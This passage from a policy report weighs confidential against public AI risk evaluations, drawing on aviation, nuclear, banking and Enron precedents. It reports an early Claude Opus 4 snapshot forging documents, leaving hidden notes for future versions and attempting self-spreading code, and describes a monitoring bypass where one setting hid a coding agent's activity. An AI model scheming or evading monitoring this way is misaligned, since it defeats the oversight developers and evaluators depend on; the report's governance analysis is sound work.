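Buck also classified existing and proposed assessments in a table, which suggests how difficult it is to use company secrets and still make companies easy to compare. The public ratings make comparison easy but use no private evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic, and David Rein's tests of the company's monitoring, draw on company secrets, but their results are hard to compare with any others. Only two entries combine company secrets with even moderately easy comparison, and both were proposals that nobody had carried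 out. This is one person's classification, but it matches what evaluators have published.

The public can therefore get either rankings based on little evidence or more detailed evidence that doesn't rank companies. An evaluator could ease this trade-off by asking every company the same few questions and publishing only whether each one answered. Readers could then compare which companies didn't answer without seeing any confidential information, although a company might refuse to take part on those terms.

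### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Apollo Research's advice to Anthropic in 2025 is the best real case for testing these arguments. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot, a version of the model saved partway through development. Apollo looked for sabotage and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developer or user wants.

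Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future versions of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo did not think these attempts would have worked in practice, or that the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. It still told Anthropic, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

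The public learned of this on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic quoted the advice and replied to it in the system card for the finished model. Anthropic said the results largely matched what its own staff had seen, and it found the increase over an earlier model "highly concerning". It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault not yet fixed in that snapshot, an excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt (text given to a model before a conversation to tell it how to behave). In most of its tests, Apollo instructed the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences, and some tests used unconvincing company names such as "SocialMedia Co."

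Anthropic had not run the same tests on the finished model. It concluded from its own similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo again for the final version, but added that companies that admit to no risks are far worse.

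Apollo Research published the missing comparison on 19 June 2025, four weeks after the release, in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*. It covers seven tasks in two main settings. In one setting, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal and that nothing else mattered. The finished model schemed about as often as the snapshot, doing better on four tasks and worse on three. In the other setting, Apollo gave the model a goal without any such pressure, or in one task no goal at all. There the finished model schemed roughly half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic's belief about the finished model therefore looks a little generous, at least when the model is compared with Anthropic's earlier ones.

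Suppose Apollo had instead published its advice to Anthropic immediately. One of the documents the snapshot forged is dated 29 April 2025. If Apollo ran the test around then, the public would have had about three weeks' warning.

Early publication would probably have helped mainly by putting pressure on Anthropic to repeat the tests before the release. Users would then have known on the first day that the model still schemed under strong instructions. Apollo had also advised against internal use, and early publication would have told outsiders about that danger, which a system card on release day comes too late to do. But outsiders could have done little about internal use except complain, and the Anthropic staff who could act on the advice already had it.

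The judgement would also have been premature in all three ways. Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, what danger level Anthropic had assigned to it, or which safeguards the finished model would have. Readers would not have had Anthropic's explanation about the system prompts. Anthropic had not yet made the changes that later halved scheming in one of the settings. Many readers would probably have read a warning about an unfinished version as a judgement of the finished product.

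A month later, Apollo Research was unsure whether its advice had been "overly cautious". It described the advice as a soft recommendation, and said people had sometimes misunderstood it even when they could read it next to Anthropic's reply. It would have preferred to say that ordinary users were likely to encounter some deception, and that Anthropic should find the cause and do further safety training before using the model. Apollo could have said this at the time without more evidence, so some of the misunderstanding came from the wording, and waiting would not have prevented it.

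Early tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that an obvious fault can hide subtler ones, because testers may blame the obvious fault for behaviour that has another cause. If so, Anthropic's explanation of Apollo's results might have hidden a different problem, and probably only a second round of outside testing on the finished model would have found it.

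Anthropic's ability to reply was also limited. In its later risk report on the model, Anthropic wrote that Apollo had not given it the full details of the tests. Apollo may have withheld them to stop developers from training models to pass the tests, which would be a sensible precaution. But a developer that cannot see a test will struggle to explain a bad result or show that it has fixed the problem. Apollo could have solved this by rerunning the tests before the release.

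On balance, publishing immediately would have been less useful than testing again. Three weeks of public argument about a flawed snapshot would have told users little about the model they were going to get. It seems a more serious failing that people then used the released model for four weeks without Apollo's results.

### Whether developers have punished critics

There seems to be no documented case of a leading AI developer cutting off an evaluator that published an adverse judgement. If the chilling effect is strong, some developer should have done so by now.

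In most known cases, developers kept sharing information after a public risk judgement. Three months after the system card quoted Apollo's advice, Anthropic began its first document review with METR and passed on Apollo's private report on the snapshot. It also let Apollo publish the comparison between the snapshot and the finished model. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6, which is another way to avoid a premature judgement.

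By August 2026, Apollo's list had no later entry for Anthropic, though Apollo had since tested three more OpenAI models and one from Meta. Neither Apollo nor Anthropic has given a reason. The timing gives some reason to doubt that this was retaliation for the adverse advice, since the gap began nine months after the advice became public and Apollo tested two Anthropic models in between. Anthropic may have chosen other evaluators, or Apollo may have decided that the tests were no longer informative.

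METR kept working with Anthropic and OpenAI after criticising them, and the UK's AI Security Institute kept testing OpenAI's models. In September 2026, four months after faulting Anthropic's evidence, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from outside the confidential channels. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) says that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Klyman and colleagues think most companies don't help these researchers for fear of exposing flaws in their own products. This is evidence that developers sometimes react badly to unwelcome findings. But someone who tests a public product without an agreement is in a weaker position than METR or Apollo, and companies may find it easier to suspend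 an account than to end a relationship they have advertised.

The lack of documented retaliation is only partly reassuring. A developer can punish an evaluator without announcing it, by letting an agreement expire or answering fewer questions, and the evaluator may say nothing in the hope of regaining access. Evaluators also soften or delay their judgements beforehand, as METR did when it left some unflattering claims out of its four-company report. If evaluators always hold back enough to keep developers cooperative, developers will never need to retaliate, even if they would be willing to.

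The published cases have not tested the claim in its purest form either, because no evaluator seems to have taken confidential evidence and then published an adverse judgement without warning. Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice itself, and developers usually check an evaluator's text before it appears. If an evaluator did publish without warning, developers would very likely react badly, but they would be reacting to the broken agreement as well as the judgement.

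Access can also tighten for reasons unrelated to criticism. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would review its whole approach to outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It did so because of that summer's accident at the AI Security Institute and a similar one at Irregular, a security company. If evaluators now find it harder to get models with safeguards removed, it would be a mistake to blame public risk judgements.

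OpenAI reviewed its terms for all testers after two of them had accidents, which also suggests that one evaluator's conduct can affect all the others. A company might react the same way to a premature judgement, and other evaluators would then suffer along with the one that published it. This is a particular concern because some evaluators have more to lose than others. Buck says that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that being shut out of them would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. Redwood can therefore risk being blunter than METR, but METR might lose access as a result.

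## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and banking

Outside evaluators have worked with AI developers only since 2023, so nobody has seen whether the relationship can survive decades of criticism. Confidential safety channels in aviation, nuclear power and banking are much older. They show what people will tell an outsider, on what terms, and what harm secrecy can do, though few of them directly test the effect of a public risk judgement.

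### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines.

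The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting near misses. It promised not to punish most reported mistakes. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains why most aviation organisations opposed the scheme anyway. People who reported a near miss might be admitting that they had broken rules the FAA itself enforced. Pilots also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied for its earlier work on near collisions. In a previous reporting scheme, which ran from 1968 to 1971, the FAA had withdrawn its promise of immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme.

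The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA does aviation research but cannot discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

Both schemes offered immunity, so the most obvious difference was who received the reports. This is probably the best evidence from any industry that the choice of recipient matters. It isn't a clean experiment, because the FAA had also won over the main aviation organisations by agreeing to remove the names of airlines and aircraft models from the data. The tenfold figure comes from congressional testimony in which the industry was defending the scheme.

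### How the NASA system protects reporters

NASA's staff first check each report for crimes and accidents, which the confidentiality promise does not cover. They forward those reports, with the reporter's name, to the Justice Department or to the board that investigates crashes. For other reports, an analyst may call the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes everything that could identify a person or company, returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

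Patterns often matter more than any one report. Controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night down to 3,500 feet, then steered the plane over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second report of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. In the reporting system's first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, NASA received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of the alerts. Reynard, who directed the system for NASA, argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that this kind of feedback sustains the system, because people stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it.

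Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity prevents the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Under transactional immunity, the FAA waives the punishment even if it learns of the violation from another source. He considers use immunity essential and thinks a system might work without transactional immunity.

The FAA nearly tested this in 1979, when its administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish transactional immunity. He said that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots over two years, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the scheme, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not checked with NASA in time. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association predicted that nobody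 would describe an incident in detail if the FAA could then build a case against them.

Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, immunity covered only the person who filed the report, where it had previously covered everyone involved in the incident. The FAA could also record a violation, though it would not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. Today this protection applies only if the violation was accidental, the reporter had no other violation in the previous five years, and the report reaches NASA within 10 days.

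Reporting grew after the change instead of collapsing. NASA had been receiving about 5,000 reports a year before it. The average over the system's first 19 years was more than 15,000, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 in 2023, out of more than two million since 1976. Online forms and reports that arrive through airlines' own schemes explain some of the growth, so narrower immunity may still have deterred some people. But the industry's warning was exaggerated, at least for a change that left the core promise intact. People who benefit from confidentiality, including AI developers, have reason to overstate how much of it they need.

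### Why reports cannot measure accident rates

A rising number of reports may mean that flying is becoming more dangerous, that more people are flying, or that pilots trust NASA more. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that does not mean each flight became 39% safer.

The FAA warns that data from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System should not generally be used to determine trends. People involved in an incident decide for themselves whether to report it, and some have never heard of the system. Others file mainly to protect themselves. FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond complained in 1979 that one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. NASA does not verify the reports, and the FAA's *Business Rules* states that fewer than 20% of them enter the database.

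NASA tried to measure rates separately, with a survey sent to more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that the National Research Council had concluded the results were unreliable for this purpose because of flaws in the survey's design. The European Commission had a similar problem with AI developers' incident reports in 2026. Voluntary reports are good for discovering that a problem exists, but finding out how common it is requires a systematic count, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack eventually made.

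### How far aviation resembles AI

NASA publishes de-identified reports in a searchable database, sends out alerts and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. None of this seems to have deterred people from reporting. In the FAA's schemes, they were deterred by the prospect of punishment, which depends on somebody knowing who they are. The aviation evidence therefore supports protecting people who report, but gives little reason to keep the contents of their reports secret.

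Removing names from a report hides an AI developer's identity less well than a pilot's. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a report without names would often still identify the company. For example, most people could easily have guessed which developer's agents had attacked Hugging Face, even if the report had not named it.

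Pilots may be better compared with developers' employees than with the developers themselves. Pilots report to NASA on their own behalf, and their airlines do not approve the text. AI developers together employ thousands of people, enough to keep an engineer who reports a near miss anonymous if the recipient removes details that only a few colleagues could know. A promise of immunity from the government would not protect engineers enough, however, because they mostly have to fear their employer, whereas pilots feared the regulator.

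NASA's system also leaves accountability to others. The FAA still investigates violations, and airlines must still file the reports that other rules require. NASA (2017) states that the system is neither an enforcement system nor a channel for whistleblowers.

### Private inspections in nuclear power

In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody passed the lesson on effectively to other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after a similar failure, and part of the reactor core melted.

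American utilities responded to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every operator of a US nuclear plant belongs to this nonprofit. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and interview its employees. INPO grades the plant and gives its findings to the utility, but does not publish them.

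Pressure from other companies takes the place of publicity. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the industry's belief that an accident at one plant could shut down all of them. INPO tells the chief executives privately how the plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who think he is endangering their business. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The executives and the insurer understand the subject well and have money at stake, so they may be harder to mislead than the public.

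This pressure was not always enough by itself. Rees writes that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then attacked the utility's recovery plan as inadequate, and the company's top two executives left in 1988. INPO's private criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

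Safety at American nuclear plants improved greatly in the decades after Three Mile Island. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and stationed its own inspectors at every site.

Secrecy also kept some safety warnings from people living near nuclear plants. In a 1991 audit, GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had not issued its own public warning because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. A confidential channel can reduce what the public learns even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because officials see no need to repeat the work.

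INPO's members had less to lose by sharing than AI developers do. In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies, so a better way of running a reactor gave a company in Ohio no advantage over one in Georgia. AI developers sell competing products to the same customers, and a rival could use some of the evidence about risk to build a better model. They may share a fear that one company's disaster would bring heavy regulation on all of them, but they have no equivalent of INPO's inspections. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange passes on only the information that its members choose to give.

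### Public-records law and voluntary submissions

INPO gave copies of its reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The law's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that courts had long treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain similar information in future.

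In August 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the campaigners. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* summarises the new rule, under which the government may keep secret commercial or financial information that a company volunteers and would not customarily release to the public. The court reasoned that the government has an interest in continuing to receive such information, and that companies might stop volunteering it if the government passed it on. The rule applied even though the NRC could have ordered the utilities to hand over the reports.

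The court thus accepted a version of the chilling effect as a matter of law, but this was a prediction, and the ruling prevented it from being tested. If the court had ruled the other way, INPO might have kept sending its reports because its members needed good relations with the agency that licensed them. It might equally have sent blander ones.

The Supreme Court changed the law in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops received from the federal food-stamp programme. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the court held six to three that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm.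 The court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

The decision makes it safer for AI developers to give documents to a federal body such as the US testing centre. But it also weakened the link between secrecy and the purpose given for it in 1992, which was to keep information flowing. Since 2019 officials can withhold a company's private information without asking whether anyone would have stopped sharing it. The same test now applies whether the company volunteered the information or had to provide it, so companies gain less by volunteering.

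The exemption does not allow an agency to withhold documents from Congress, and it applies only to federal records. METR is a private organisation, so the public has no right to request its files.

### What banks tell their supervisors

American bank supervisors examine each bank regularly and rate its condition. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks* notes that only the bank's top management learns the rating. The bank is not allowed to publish it.

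*Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, sets out the case for this secrecy. Supervisors depend partly on what bankers tell them. If investors will see the results, a banker has more to gain by making the bank look healthy, so the supervisor must spend more on checking the answers or punish lies more heavily.

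Prescott also defended the ban on banks publishing their own results. If publication were voluntary, the healthiest banks would publish and the others would feel pressure to follow to avoid looking weak, so allowing publication has the same effect as requiring it. His argument also applies to AI developers, who often cite favourable outside tests in their system cards. If evaluators kept adverse findings private while developers published the good ones, readers would eventually learn to treat silence as bad news, and confidentiality would no longer protect anyone. Applied consistently, Prescott's rule would also bar developers from publishing favourable findings.

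CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) objects that Prescott considered the drawbacks of publishing ratings but not the benefits. Investors who can see that a bank is weak may force it to change. Banks also have reason to mislead supervisors when ratings stay secret, so supervisors need penalties for lying whether or not they publish the ratings. The blog proposes raising the penalties and publishing. That would work for the European Commission, but METR cannot fine anyone, so Prescott's worry applies more strongly to METR.

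Supervisors can use leniency as well as penalties to get honest answers. In the model in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, supervisors who keep results confidential get honest reports by treating banks more leniently than the evidence justifies. Investors know about this leniency, so they charge banks more to borrow. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator that leaves out unflattering findings to keep a developer talking, as METR did in its four-company report. The model also predicts that publishing results is better when the supervisor's method of measuring risk is inaccurate. If that is also true of AI, the immaturity of safety testing is a reason to publish more, although people usually cite it as a reason to wait. However, the model is about banks and their lenders, and nobody has adapted it to AI companies.

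### Stress tests

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has also run stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. It published each bank's results in 2009 but gave less detail in 2011.

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reviews the theory and identifies several drawbacks of publishing results. Banks may make worse decisions to look good on the test, investors may overreact to the news, and traders may stop doing their own research, which leaves supervisors with less information from market prices. The paper still concludes that publication is worthwhile because it makes the financial system more stable. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* describes Goldstein and Sapra's remedies, which include keeping the test models secret so that banks cannot prepare for them, while publishing enough about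 each bank's investments for outsiders to see whether it gamed the test. An AI evaluator could do much the same by keeping its test questions secret and publishing detailed results.

Whether to publish test results depends partly on what the test is for. The Richmond Fed accepts that the government had to publish stress test results because the tests were meant to restore investors' confidence, but it does not think the same reasoning necessarily applies to routine examinations. In 2020, when the Federal Reserve planned not to publish individual banks' results from its pandemic analysis, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti called disclosure the main point of a stress test in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*.

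An AI evaluator that helps a developer find gaps in its monitoring resembles a routine bank examiner, and can do most of its good in private. If the developer invites the evaluator in to reassure the public, the evaluation is more like a stress test, and the results must be public to serve that purpose.

### Evidence on publication

The banking arguments are mostly theoretical, and little research exists on publishing what examiners find, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The closest real test involves regulators' formal orders against troubled banks rather than examiners' findings. American regulators generally kept these orders secret until a 1989 law required them to publish them. *Observing Enforcement* (2022), by Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy, compares the periods before and after the change.

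They found that publication led regulators to issue more orders, intervene sooner and rely more on signs of trouble that the public could see. Regulators also wrote longer orders with more standard legal wording. Customers withdrew uninsured deposits from the banks named in the orders. Banks improved their capital and loan quality, yet failing banks failed faster.

Some of this fits Prescott's concern. Regulators may have relied more on public signals because their private information had become less useful, or only because they wanted evidence they could defend openly. The earlier intervention suggests a benefit of publication, since regulators have less room to delay when they know outsiders will see their decisions. The study did not measure how frankly bankers spoke to examiners, and it covers a period of widespread bank failures, so it cannot settle whether publication makes bankers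 less frank. It does suggest that people debating the issue have given too little thought to how secrecy affects regulators themselves.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the following month. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had identified weaknesses in its management, its planning for a loss of deposits and its handling of interest-rate risk. The review concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

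The confidential channel had worked for collecting information, but outsiders could not see that the findings were accumulating, so they could not ask why supervisors were moving so slowly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank's investments and uninsured deposits.

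That is plausible but far from certain. The bank's public accounts already showed that its bonds had lost about as much value as its entire equity, and most investors paid little attention until it announced a loss and an attempt to raise money on 8 March. Publishing the findings could also have started the run months earlier. According to the ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig had proposed a compromise when he was vice chairman of the agency that insures American bank deposits: large banks would disclose the most significant findings themselves, alongside management's explanation.

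The best reason for secrecy in banking is the danger of a run, in which even a healthy bank can fail because people believe it is weak. The case for secrecy is weaker in AI on this point, because an evaluator's criticism does not make a model more dangerous. Publishing the details of a specific weakness can help attackers, but an evaluator can leave those details out.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

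Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had much better access to the energy company Enron than any AI evaluator has had to a developer. It had audited Enron since the 1980s and kept staff permanently in Enron's Houston offices. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, slightly more than half of it for non-audit work.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive accounting and the risks of its dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief. They also noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client and approved its accounts. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and in December it went bankrupt.

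Enron shared a great deal with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had strong reasons to avoid offending it. Andersen prematurely told the public that Enron's accounts were sound and kept its doubts inside the firm. Frank communication between a company and its reviewer is of little use to anyone else if the reviewer will not act on what it learns.

Enron's payments to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, probably did more damage than the confidentiality of the audits. Confidentiality did make the conflict of interest harder to detect, because the only outsiders who regularly inspected Andersen's work were other accounting firms. METR avoids the most obvious parallel by refusing payment, but developers covered by the Illinois law will hire their own auditors, as Enron did.

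In 2002, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. The board publishes part of each inspection report but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction by then. The threat of publication, which was absent from the findings against Silicon Valley Bank, gives the firm a reason to cooperate. But clients never learn about problems the firm has fixed, even if those problems affected earlier audits.

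### The conditions that made confidentiality productive

The channels differ most in how many people report, and in who can punish or compel them.

| Channel | Who provides information | Can the recipient punish them? | Who can compel information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | No | The FAA and crash investigators |
| INPO's inspections | Every US nuclear operator | Only through peers and insurers | The NRC |
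| Bank examinations | Every US bank | Yes | The same supervisors |
| Andersen's audit | Enron | No, and Enron could dismiss it | The securities regulator |
| Voluntary AI evaluation | A few developers | No, and developers can end its access | The European Commission and, to a lesser extent, US authorities |

Having many reporters helps hide each one's identity, lets the recipient see patterns, and prevents any single reporter from seriously weakening the system by leaving. NASA's reporting system loses almost nothing when one pilot stops submitting reports, but METR would lose much of what it knows about the most advanced models if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped working with it. A developer therefore has bargaining power that no pilot ever had. Channels for individual employees to report would reduce that power.

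The recipient's lack of punitive powers matters mainly when reporting is voluntary. Bank supervisors can punish the people they question and still learn a good deal, because banks must answer. In 1975 the FAA made the mistake of relying on goodwill while holding the power to punish. The US government may be repeating that mistake with its testing centre, which still relies on developers' goodwill. In 2026 the White House planned to move the centre's leaders closer to the officials who decide whether a model can be released.

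Where a separate body can compel answers, companies can no longer safely stay silent instead of using a voluntary channel. INPO got the changes it wanted at Peach Bottom only after the NRC had closed the plant, and airlines that share near misses with NASA must still report accidents. In the sharing model, such a body makes silence worse for a company without making the voluntary channel more threatening. Europe has this arrangement in outline, but California's reporting office lacks the power to compel answers.

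Even when all three conditions are met, someone has to act on the information. NASA's alerts go to people who can repaint a runway or redraw a chart, and many of them reply. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the authority to act but, without public scrutiny, moved too slowly.

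## Rules for publishing findings from private evidence

The board that inspects American auditing firms can publish its criticisms of a firm if the firm does not address them within 12 months. Most reviews of AI developers have no such rule, so the developer and the evaluator have to agree on how much to publish, who edits the text, when it comes out and what happens if the developer objects. Terms that make a developer more willing to share often make it harder for the public to hold the developer to account, though some terms weaken accountability much more than others.

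### How much to publish

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication. At the lowest, the public never learns that a review took place. At the next, the evaluator names the developer and gives the purpose and dates of the review, but no findings. A summary report adds the main findings and recommendations, the evaluator's access and the limits of the work. A detailed report also explains the methods, evidence and reasoning. At every level, the developer privately receives the full findings.

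Developers can most easily accept a review that nobody hears about, because it gives attackers, competitors and opposing lawyers nothing to use. It can still make a model safer if the developer fixes what the evaluator finds. But if the developer does nothing, nobody outside can press it to act. The US testing centre has worked in close to this much secrecy since June 2026.

Publishing only the fact that a review took place may mislead readers, who could take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are sound. The developer then gets credit for inviting evaluators without risking criticism. But journalists and legislators at least learn that findings exist and whom to ask for them.

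A summary takes less work to prepare and to check for secrets, but readers cannot test its conclusions. The two sides also have to agree on what belongs in it. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave out near misses because nobody was hurt, even when a near miss reveals an important weakness.

A detailed report lets other researchers find mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning and lets other developers look for the same weakness in their own systems. But it also contains more that a developer may want removed, so negotiations over the text can delay publication. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months, the same interval as California's default for summaries of internal risk.

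A long report can lack detail, so Charnock and colleagues put more weight on clear commitments about what the evaluator will publish than on length. For example, after Anthropic's redactions, METR's October 2026 assessment gave readers little more than a summary on whether bottlenecks would slow the company's research.

They also want the developer to publish a response listing the recommendations it will adopt, with deadlines, and its reasons for declining the others. This is probably the least burdensome way to increase accountability, because the developer reveals little about its technology and the public gets a promise it can later check.

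### Who controls the text

A right to approve the whole report protects developers most. Anthropic still has this right over evaluators at the lowest of its three levels of access. Even if a developer never vetoes a report, readers of a favourable one cannot know whether the developer would have blocked an unfavourable one. An evaluator that expects a veto may also soften its conclusions.

A right to correct factual errors is much easier to justify, since an evaluator new to a company's systems will misunderstand some of them. But a developer could use it to dispute judgements or to delay a report with repeated objections. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer get limited time to point out errors, that the evaluator decide what to change, and that the two sides be able to publish any remaining disagreement alongside the findings.

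They would also let the developer redact sensitive information on narrow grounds while the evaluator remains the editor. Their limits resemble those that Amodei proposed in September 2026. By their account, he would let a developer remove four kinds of information:

- security-sensitive information
- legally privileged information
- commercially sensitive information
- information that a third party gave in confidence

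A developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Withholding findings on security grounds is the easiest to defend, because details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Legal privilege mainly protects advice from lawyers, but a company that has its lawyers run every incident inquiry might claim privilege over much of the record. Withholding findings on third-party grounds could protect a customer whose data an agent exposed, although that customer might prefer publication.

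Commercial sensitivity is the broadest of the four. Much of the information METR needed to measure how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating would also have helped competitors. A finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, and a ban on redacting findings "simply" because they are unfavourable does not settle who decides whether to redact it. Requiring a written reason for each redaction would help. Anthropic gave reasons for redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which allowed METR to point out that one of the reasons was wrong.

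### What a redaction statement can tell readers

A redaction statement is the evaluator's public account of whether readers might reach a different conclusion, or be more or less confident in the same one, if they could see the removed material. The evaluator first reaches its own conclusions using all the evidence, then makes this judgment after the developer has marked what it wants to remove. Sato's list of the cuts to METR's evaluation of GPT-5 was an informal example.

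Whether a redaction affects an evaluator's conclusions depends on how broadly the evaluator words them. Suppose a developer's monitor catches 83 of 100 test attacks, and the evaluator concludes that it catches most attacks. The developer then redacts the figure. The evaluator can honestly say that the redaction did not affect its conclusion, which would have been the same for 60 attacks or 95. But someone deciding whether to rely on the monitor needs the actual figure.

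The number of tests also matters because it affects how uncertain a score is. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that succeeds at 83 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 74% to 89%. Readers can't judge this uncertainty if a report gives the percentage but not the number of tests, and the evaluator may not think to mention the omission.

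An evaluator's statement would be more useful if it also said whether the evidence it left out made the evaluator more or less worried. Developers might object that even this reveals too much. The table of evidence in METR's October assessment was a smaller step. Researchers can ask about a gap in such a table, but they can do little with a general assurance that nothing important is missing.

Readers also need to know how much the evaluator saw. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels from AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. The levels range from short audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An evaluator could publish the level of its assessment even if the developer redacted everything else.

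### When to publish

Under coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, allows a set period for a fix, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team usually waits 30 days after the fix before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only 7 days.

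The deadline works because the researcher does not need the maker's permission. An evaluator inside an AI company usually needs permission because it has signed a confidentiality agreement, so that agreement has to include the deadline from the start. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a period for fixing each problem and later check whether the fix works.

A 90-day wait may be too long for a model that is already working inside the company. An ordinary software flaw does most of its harm after an attacker learns of it, so secrecy protects users while the maker prepares a fix. When the flaw is in internal monitoring, the possible attacker is the model itself. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting removed the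 label, so the agent's activity bypassed the monitoring entirely. An agent might discover this bypass by itself, even if people kept it secret.

A fix to a model is harder to verify than a software patch. A programmer can usually test whether a patch closes a hole. If a developer retrains a deceptive model and it stops deceiving in tests, the model may have improved or may have learned to recognise the tests. A rule that delays publication until the problem is fixed could therefore delay it indefinitely or allow it too soon.

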